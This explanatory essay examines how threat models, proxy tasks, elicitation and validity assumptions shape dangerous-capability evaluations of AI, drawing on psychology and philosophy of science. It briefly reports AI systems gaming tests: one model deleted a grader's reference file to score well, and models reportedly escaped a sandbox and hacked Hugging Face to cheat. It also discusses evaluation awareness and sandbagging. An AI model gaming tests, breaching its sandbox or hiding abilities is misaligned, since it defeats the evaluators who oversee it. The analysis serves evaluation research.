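# How threat models determine what dangerous-capability evaluations measure

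## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the threat models behind them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. A tester might give the model a computer network to break into, ask it to fix a failing laboratory procedure, or check whether it can copy itself onto another machine. Companies and governments run these tests because general-purpose models pick up unintended abilities in training, some of which could be useful to a terrorist, a criminal, or a model acting on its own.

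Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the best-known rationale for dangerous-capability evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political upheaval. They wanted test results to inform decisions about training (developers might pause a run after a bad result), release and its safeguards, security, and what developers tell governments and the public.

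Developers test their own models because they know the design and have deeper access than any outsider. Many have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and how it responds. Outside groups also test models, including ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit team that tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves before their wider release.

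Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It has no veto over releases, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that it is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and leaves release decisions to the companies.

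The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

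A 2026 executive order assigned a group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with a model that meets the standard before its first release to "trusted partners". Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that officials had given no details of the metrics. A month later, the White House had still not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know that the tests concern hacking, but not which attacker or attack the testers have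 in mind.

### What a threat model contains

That missing information is the threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, the steps and resources involved, and where AI makes a difference. Anyone who tests an AI model with a hacking puzzle has assumed something about who hacks and what they find hard, whether or not they wrote it down.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through an example threat model in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. The actor is a software developer with no security background who works for a critical infrastructure operator, such as a power company. The developer's resources are ordinary programming skill, some knowledge of the systems and access to the company's internal network. The pathway, meaning the sequence of steps that leads to the harm, runs from the developer's own machine to more important machines on the network and ends in harm such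 as a wiped server. The bottleneck, meaning the step that most limits success, is moving from machine to machine, which security specialists call lateral movement.

The parts of a threat model depend on each other, so changing one changes what the evaluation should test. An attacker outside the company would first have to research the target, and a model that did this well would be a real help. An insider already knows the target, so evaluators would learn little about the insider's chances by testing the same skill.

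*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to a partly built ladder and the harm to a gate at some height. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so a novice stays far below the gate, while a state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry may get noticeably closer. On this view, evaluators cannot say how dangerous a model is without specifying who would use it.

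### From threat model to decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a model's release, and worries that an insider at a power company could misuse it. Getting from that worry to a decision requires several choices.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says that it must add safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) said that it sets thresholds by studying the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum capability a model would need to play a role. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its thresholds to the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, so a path nobody foresees gets no threshold. Another developer looks at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, according to its policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That condition is demanding, since help that an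 attacker could get elsewhere would presumably not count.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold for the insider scenario: code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10 percent of attempts, measured against the security products that the country's infrastructure uses. They offer the 10 percent as a working assumption. The scenario doesn't determine the figure, and an official who feared a single attempt on a nuclear plant might well want a lower one.

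Nobody can run this test on a working power station, so the evaluator builds a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, such as a mock network. The evaluator must then decide how well to defend the network and whether to let the model use the internet. A model with internet access may look up a known flaw, in which case the test no longer measures whether it can find new ones. But removing access makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are nearly always online. Several evaluators have used ready-made puzzles from a student hacking competition, but some of these test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, so a good score on them is no evidence of a dangerous skill.

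Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. Testers can also use a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and split up a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best available scaffold raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. How much effort is enough again depends on the actor, since an intelligence agency might retrain a model but an office worker with one evening to spend will not.

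Evaluators must then turn the model's behavior into a score. Scoring the whole attack as pass or fail suits a threat model in which the AI works alone. If the threat is a person who needs help with one step, partial credit is more informative, because a model that fails at the last stage may already have supplied the part the person lacked. Gekker and colleagues note that whether a 5 percent success rate is alarming depends on the threat model. Scores can also be wrong. In one debugging task, the grader compared the model's output with the contents of a file, and the model got nearly full marks by deleting the file and submitting nothing.

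The decision can follow automatically from the score, or experts can weigh the score with other evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) describes wider assessments that build on its early-warning tests and end in an explicit judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. A test that misses a real danger lets it through, while one that is too strict holds back a useful model and makes people more likely to ignore the next alarm. Gekker and colleagues therefore want arguments about thresholds settled before the results come in. Even then, a score covers only some of the links in the threat model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the institute's results as what systems can do in controlled tests, and expressly not as an assessment of real-world risk.

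### The main forms of test

Question sets are the form of evaluation that takes the fewest resources. The UK AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent between 2021 and 2023. Its staff treat such sets as "broad but shallow" tests that show where to investigate further. A multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model understood the answer or guessed it, and lack of knowledge is seldom the only obstacle on a pathway to harm.

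In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to work through many steps without help. Examples include capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, and tasks set in whole simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models finished fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and over 40 percent by mid-2025. Agent tasks are the natural test when the threat model assumes that the AI does most of the work.

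An uplift trial is a closer match for threat models in which a person does the work. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated baseline of other tools. In one such trial by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The trial measures uplift because it has this comparison group. An earlier study for the institute, on whether models help novices carry out cyberattacks, had no such group and relied on the opinion of security experts, so it is much weaker evidence of what novices would gain. The virus trial is also limited, because someone with a workable plan would still have to carry it out to recover a virus.

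Expert red-teaming is less structured. Specialists spend time with the model, follow up anything odd and try to get around its safeguards. They too need an attacker in mind. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes the range of attackers Google imagined for some of its exercises, from a determined person with several hours to spare and no advanced coding skill to attackers able to retrain the model.

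### Misuse and misalignment

All these forms of test can be used to study two different threats. Misuse is harm by a person who uses the model, and misalignment is harm by a model that pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Testers can then measure capability without first settling how likely misuse or misalignment is.

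*FUSE* (2026), a recent evaluation framework, defines dangerous capability as the ability to help an adversary advance along a misuse path. It explicitly excludes the behavior of agents that act by themselves over long periods, so a low score should not reassure someone worried about such agents.

The two fears also overlap in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, and the models used that skill in a way their operators had not intended.

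### Where the usual list of dangers came from

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and said the list was not exhaustive. Most were useful for gaining influence or threatening security. Others, such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test), would help a misaligned model escape oversight. The list left out broadly useful skills like browsing the internet, and the paper set aside harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society. It also named "unknown threat models" among the limits of model evaluation, since nobody can foresee every way a disaster could happen.

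Google soon turned much of the list into tests. *Gemini* summarizes a first round in five areas, and Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed with a full paper in March 2024. The models attempted hacking puzzles with access to a command line, tried to persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversation, and worked as agents on tasks that involved acquiring resources. Experts graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while more than 360 chemistry questions had fixed answers and no human graders. The models solved entry-level hacking puzzles but struggled with longer ones, had mixed success at persuasion, and were far from succeeding at most of the agent tasks. The models are now long out of date, but the division into areas has lasted.

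A research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites both papers and gives a similar list.

| Capability on the 2023 list | Google's first tests of Gemini | Singapore agenda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Hacking puzzles, finding flaws in code | Listed |
| Deception | Conversations with people | Listed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Conversations with people | Listed, as psychological manipulation |
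| Political strategy | None reported | Not listed |
| Weapons acquisition | Questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Listed, as knowledge in those four fields |
| Long-horizon planning | No separate test | Only under loss of control |
| AI development | In part, through tasks on self-improvement | Listed |
| Situational awareness | Noticing and changing the systems around it | Discussed as an obstacle to testing |
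| Self-proliferation | Tasks on acquiring resources | Listed, under loss of control |

Political strategy no longer appears, although the 2023 definition of extreme harm included political upheaval. The agenda also gives prominence to harms well below the 2023 scale, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people in harmful beliefs, because incidents of both kinds have already happened. The role of situational awareness has changed the most. In 2023 it was an ability for testers to look for, but by 2026 it had begun to make the tests themselves less reliable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw many signs that one of that year's Claude models recognized when it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

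## Why an evaluation result depends on assumptions it does not test

Apollo Research's tests depended on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Every evaluation result depends on assumptions, most of which get less attention than this one. Philosophers of science call the general problem theory-ladenness, meaning that what people observe, and what they conclude from it, depends on theory they already hold.

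### How theory enters an observation

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who worked around 1900, made an early version of the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, Duhem held that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups. A hypothesis predicts nothing until someone adds assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the physicist knows that something in the group is false, but not which part.

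One of Duhem's examples was Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's followers reasoned that if light is a stream of particles, it should travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found the opposite, and the physicist Arago seems to have thought that this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the result counted only against the particle theory combined with Newton's assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and a determined defender of the theory could have changed those assumptions.

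It isn't always obvious which assumption to drop. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn later extended the idea from testing theories to observation. Their versions differ widely, as John Norton notes in *Terminal obsession*, so it helps to separate three claims.

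People's theories guide what they observe. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives a medical example from the philosopher Kristen Intemann. Studies that rate home births as less safe for low-risk parents typically count deaths, which are rare at home and in hospital, and leave out caesareans and surgical cuts, which are more common in hospital. Similarly, an AI tester who has an outside hacker in mind will record whether a model can break into a network, but may never check whether it can talk an employee into handing over a password.

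Theory also provides the terms observers use to describe what they see. A doctor who sees a feverish patient with red spots might report red spots, measles symptoms or measles, depending on the doctor's rules for using those words. Suppose a model types a series of commands on a mock network. From the same log, one evaluator might write that the model listed the machines it could reach, another that it carried out reconnaissance, and a third that it showed offensive cyber capability.

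Finally, the conclusion drawn from a result depends on theory. A nurse who treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever assumes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that thermometers of that kind, used in that way, track body temperature. The equivalent assumption in AI testing is that doing well on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is evidence of the broader ability. Kalaitzidis (2026) calls this the "transferability assumption" in *The Evaluation Trap*, and also argues that developers optimize for benchmarks until the benchmark effectively defines the ability. This worry seems weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations, since a developer has little to gain from a high score on a weapons test.

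These problems need different remedies. An outsider can correct a loaded description by reading the log, but the log can't show what a test would have found if nobody ran it. Checking whether a conclusion follows from a result takes evidence from outside the test, and psychologists have worked on how to gather that evidence since the 1950s.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The standard account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It deals with attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no fully trustworthy measure. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct gets its meaning from what the paper calls a nomological network, a set of laws that link the construct to other constructs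 and to things people can observe.

Their main example is an imaginary test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. These correlations fit the claim, but the test might instead measure academic ambition. If it did, scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. They hardly do, so the psychologist can fairly safely reject that explanation. The support for the claim comes from the whole pattern of correlations, including those that theory says should be absent.

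If a prediction from the network fails, according to Cronbach and Meehl, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Their remark that "any link in the chain may be wrong" applies Duhem's point to psychology.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of what matters, as when written questions are used to assess a skill that also takes hands-on practice. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something the test isn't meant to measure. This can make a test too hard, as when a model knows the answer but fails to put it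 in the required format. It can also make a test too easy, as when a model recognizes a benchmark and retrieves its answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses such a case, in which the score partly reflects skill at finding answer keys.

AI researchers often don't show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of the benchmarks tested ordinary abilities such as reasoning or coding, so these figures describe the field in general rather than dangerous-capability evaluations in particular. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical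 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies similar standards to studies of whether AI could escape human control. Its top rating for construct validity requires a study to rule out, or at least address, more ordinary explanations of the model's behavior, such as memorization or simply following instructions.

### The argument in four steps

In the earlier example of the insider at a power company, a developer might find that a model's code spreads through a mock network and does damage in 3 of 100 attempts. Because this is below the 10 percent threshold, the developer would conclude that the model would not give such an insider dangerous help. That conclusion arguably depends on assumptions the evaluation did not test.

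1. The score comes from proxy tasks.
2. To read the score as evidence about risk, the developer must make assumptions about the pathway, about which steps are necessary, about elicitation and about the baseline.
3. The score does not test any of these assumptions on its own.
4. So the most that anyone can test with the score is the whole set of assumptions together.

The first premise is nearly always true, although a model that finds an unknown flaw in real software has done the real thing.

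The second premise could be wrong in several ways. Real insiders might do their damage without moving from machine to machine, in which case the pathway is wrong. They might normally move that way but be able to skip the step, for instance because a colleague left an administrator's account open. The testers might have reached 30 percent instead of 3 with better tools. And the 3 percent means little unless we know how often the same insider would succeed with a search engine and free hacking software.

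The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. The test on the mock network would have produced the same 3 percent whether or not real insiders attack in this way, because it used no data about real insiders. It also did not measure the baseline, unless the testers ran it on people without the model.

If an insider uses the model to wipe a server a year later, the developer learns that at least one assumption was false, but not whether the mock network was too hard, the elicitation was too weak or the pathway was wrong. If no such attack happens that year, the developer learns even less, because perhaps nobody tried.

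Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the structure in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of added assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together imply I, but M(F) alone does not. Freiesleben and Zezulka break large inferences into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. In the insider case, the developer first uses ordinary statistics to infer from 100 attempts how the model would do in many more attempts on the same network. The developer then infers how it would do on other networks, then how good it is at network attacks in general, and finally that release is acceptable. Following the validity theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can close the whole bridge.

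When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures collected by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how well any model will do elsewhere. This suggests a weakness in using benchmark scores for capability thresholds, which depend on the second kind of claim. A developer who wants to know whether a model passes a 10 percent threshold gets limited help from learning that it beats last year's model.

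The assumptions may be true, and it may be possible to check them, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the score. For example, the developer could study how past insiders moved through networks, or run the test on people without AI. Readers also need to know what the assumptions were, which is why some researchers want developers to publish them. *The Evaluation Differential* criticizes system cards, the documents that developers release with their models, for reporting behavior alongside safety conclusions but rarely stating the reasoning that connects the two.

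### High scores and low scores

The assumptions needed to interpret a score depend on whether it is high or low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails may have the ability without anyone having found how to bring it out.

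One test measured whether models could exploit a common software flaw called a buffer overflow. GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, exploited 5 percent of the flaws in the first run. When a different team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. A regulator who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model, even though the researchers reported that result correctly.

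Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem in sociology. In 2017, researchers competed to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using 15 years of data on more than 4,200 families. They submitted 160 models, and all did poorly. The best score for predicting school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. To conclude that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable, one would have to assume that the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the data included the relevant facts. Concluding from a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation that a model lacks the capability requires similar assumptions, and evaluators usually make far fewer than 160 attempts.

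Even a lower bound on a model's ability holds only if the model succeeded by using that ability, so someone has to check how it succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart write that success "conclusively establishes" an ability, but the model that got nearly full marks by deleting a file had not shown the ability its testers wanted to measure.

| Assumption about | To conclude from a high score that risk has risen | To conclude from a low score that risk has not risen |
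|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | It is no easier than the real step | It is no harder than the real step |
| Elicitation | None needed | Testers brought out at least as much ability as an attacker could |
| Pathway | Attackers would take this route | The model opens no other route |
| Necessary steps | Help with this step raises the chance of overall success | Attackers cannot get past this step without help |
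| Baseline | Attackers could not get the same help elsewhere | Even a model this weak adds nothing to what attackers already have |

The conditions in the low-score column are harder to satisfy, mainly because of the row on pathways. A tester needs to find only one route that works to justify concern, but has to rule out every other route, including those nobody has thought of, to give reassurance.

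How much these untested assumptions matter depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs who lack money and expertise, so a low score after a serious effort is decent evidence that an amateur would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would fail. It is weakest for a misaligned model, which might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might sandbag (deliberately do badly on the test).

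### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. An attack has three steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Each percentage is the chance of completing a step, given success at the steps before it, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the three. AI helps only with step one.

| Attacker | Step one | Step two | Step three | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.25% |
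| Novice with AI | 60% | 50% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expert alone | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% |
| Expert with AI | 95% | 50% | 60% | 28.5% |

Whether the novice or the expert gains more from the AI depends on how the gain is measured. The novice gains more in relative terms, becoming six times as likely to succeed, while the expert becomes only 1.06 times as likely. The expert gains more in absolute terms, by 1.5 percentage points compared with 1.25 for the novice.

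If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances at the three steps, and AI raises the first to q₁, then

ratio of success with AI to success without it = q₁ / p₁

gain in the chance of success = (q₁ − p₁) × p₂ × p₃

An evaluator who tests only step one can work out the ratio, because steps two and three cancel out of it, but the gain depends on all three steps. Steps two and three together have a 2.5 percent chance of success for the novice and 30 percent for the expert, so a 50-point improvement at step one adds less to the novice's overall chance of success than a 5-point improvement adds to the expert's. An uplift study of step one would report a large effect on novices and a small one on experts. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would be enough to estimate how many more attacks to expect.

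That also depends on how many novices and experts try, which no test of a model can measure. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each make one attempt, the AI adds 12.5 expected successes among the novices and 0.15 among the experts. The experts account for more of the added harm only if there are more than five of them for every six novices.

The novice's result is also sensitive to the rest of the threat model. In each of these cases, the novice with AI still completes step one 60 percent of the time:

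- If novices can buy the product of step one, they already succeed 2.5 percent of the time and the AI adds nothing.
- If a search engine alone would get novices to 40 percent on step one, the AI multiplies their chance of success by 1.5 instead of 6.
- If the AI also raises step three from 5 to 20 percent, which nobody tested, overall success is 6 percent, or 24 times what the novice could manage alone.

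Evaluators can use sensitivity analysis, which means deliberately working through such variations. In this example, step three is the bottleneck for novices, so they would still fail 97.5 percent of the time even with perfect help on step one.

### "All measurement is like this"

A scientist might reply that thermometers also depend on theory without this being a problem, and philosophers now largely agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what harm assumptions do if they happen to be correct, and points out that a recorded number is useless without some. Robert Millikan assumed that charge comes in fixed units when he measured the electron's charge with oil drops. His experiment could still have shown that it does not, so the assumption did not settle the result in advance.

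The reply is right that dependence on theory is not a defect in itself, but it leaves open how well anyone can check the theory. Thermometers have a large advantage here. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged temperature by touch and noticed that mercury expanded in things that felt hot. Different observers agreed on the readings, and samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading each time. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then the thermometer had become a better guide to temperature than the sense of touch people had first used to check it.

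Dangerous-capability evaluations have no reference point as reliable as the melting points used to calibrate thermometers. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody will cause one to calibrate a test, so evaluators lack real cases to check their results against.

Some assumptions can still be checked. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported faint flashes on a screen, which supposedly showed that certain elements were giving off particles. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both states, and the two laboratories agreed to reject the data. AI testers could similarly run their test on a system that cannot have the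 ability in question, where a high score would show that the test is measuring something else.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that background assumptions do damage when they prevent an inquiry from turning up contrary evidence. In Anderson's example, researchers who assume that divorce is bad for families ask only about its bad effects, and so could never find out that some people were better off. A set of AI evaluations fails by this standard if no possible result could lead its designers to change their threat model.

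### "Abilities rise together"

A more practical objection is that models tend to improve at everything at once. If so, a test built on the wrong pathway could still serve as a warning, because a model that does well on it is probably getting better at the right pathway too.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Among benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings from tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability. The ability a benchmark is supposed to measure therefore seems to have little effect on how it ranks models. One social bias test even produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias tests.

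But the agreement was much weaker for safety, where benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the agreement elsewhere may come from the form of the tests, since benchmarks with the same scoring format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Desai and colleagues also left out any task that took more than one exchange with the model, so their results are little evidence about long tasks such as breaking into a network.

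Rankings also don't show when a model becomes dangerous. Tests of two abilities can rank every model in the same order even if one ability becomes dangerous years before the other. To use a test of the wrong ability as a warning, a developer would have to know which score on it corresponds to a dangerous level of the right one, and that requires a threat model that includes the right pathway to harm.

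Many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, assume that developers will see milder "precursor" abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a third factor, such as a general improvement that drives all of a model's abilities, could produce both in the same model. A test of an ability other than the dangerous one could then reveal that a finished model is probably dangerous, but it would give no advance notice. This may be enough to prevent misuse, because the developer can still hold the model back, but a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release.

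The objection gives developers a good reason to watch general progress and to test more carefully after a large jump, but it is a weaker reason to stop testing for specific dangers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that dangerous-capability evaluations matter for policy even when their results do not follow general benchmark averages. A developer that tracked only general progress would know that its new model was more capable, but would have to guess whether to filter the model's answers about biology or cut off its internet access.

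## How a risk gets onto the list of things tested

Most developers who test for specific dangers don't explain how they chose them. OpenAI does publish its rules. Its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts worrying abilities into two lists.

The first list, "Tracked Categories", covers help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tests every major new model for these capabilities and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place even during development.

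The second list, "Research Categories", has five entries: nuclear and radiological weapons, a model acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and copying itself, sandbagging, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these, but it sets no thresholds.

OpenAI has a Critical threshold for hacking but none for nuclear weapons, and a threshold can change how the company trains its models. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be at the hacking threshold, and another of its models had recently broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. In September, OpenAI concluded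 in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The risk must meet all five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's.

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm, regardless of how likely the pathway is or whether anyone has ever tried it. This criterion includes attacks that have never happened, which makes sense because testing needs to start before the first AI-assisted pandemic, but it excludes any harm whose pathway nobody has worked out yet.

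OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would fall below this threshold. But the threshold applies to an ability's worst case, so an ability that could also cause smaller harms can still qualify. Hacking is on the list partly because of possible attacks on military and industrial systems, and the same tests could also reveal a model that would help criminals extort money from a hospital. Abilities whose worst case is only moderately bad don't qualify. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would add up the deaths from many small incidents.

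OpenAI counts a harm as net new if people could not already cause it without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. A familiar harm also counts if its scale, the attacker or the cost would be new. Biological weapons can qualify because novices could not make them before 2021, although experts could. The criterion excludes harms that the same people could already have caused at about the same cost, such as a homemade bomb built from instructions that were easy to find.

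OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline again in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to 2021 tools would give them, enabling them to create a known threat. The year matters because 2021 came before ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using 2021 tools has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon, and that each of the next five models adds 2 percentage points. A developer who compared each model with the previous one could call every increase small. With a fixed baseline, the developer has to count the whole increase, from 2 to 12 percent.

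Nobody can run this comparison any more, because a control group given the internet today will find search engines that write AI answers and pages that AI helped to produce. Testers therefore have to estimate how the group would have done in 2021. OpenAI also varies the baseline by risk. It compares AI self-improvement with what its own researchers could do in 2024, and gives no year in its thresholds for hacking.

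OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other company.

The last criterion is that the harm must be immediate or infeasible to repair. A pandemic qualifies because no one can recall a virus once it has spread. Slow harms that society could still correct do not qualify, which may be one reason OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Excluding them makes some sense, because a company can watch for them after release and respond then.

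OpenAI applies the criteria with some flexibility. It split AI self-improvement off from an older category called model autonomy and kept it on the tracked list, although faster AI research does not directly cause deaths. OpenAI worries that new dangers would appear faster than people could oversee them, and it calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict". Nuclear weapons are on the research list, even though the path from nuclear expertise to mass death is much clearer. One advantage of tracking self-improvement is that an AI company can measure it on its own staff and code.

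### What the "measurable" criterion keeps out

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Unlike the other four criteria, which describe the danger, this one depends on what testers know how to do, so a risk can fail it and be no less dangerous.

The criterion can be read more or less strictly. In the framework itself, it seems to be enough that OpenAI could construct a test. But the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations". On that reading, a risk gets onto the list only after someone has developed tests for it. Companies have most reason to develop tests for risks they already track, so a neglected risk could stay off the list indefinitely.

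Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In the framework's first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one category. In 2025 it moved the nuclear and radiological parts to the research list. It explained that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon takes a lot of classified expertise, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and specialized equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also judged that nuclear risks are probably substantially more severe, and said it would prioritize research on them for that reason.

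The physical barriers suggest that AI would make little difference to anyone except a state that already has nuclear material and scientists. But OpenAI's description of the category includes speeding up nuclear development without being detected. Secrecy may mean that models have had less to learn from, but mostly it prevents OpenAI's staff from checking what a model knows.

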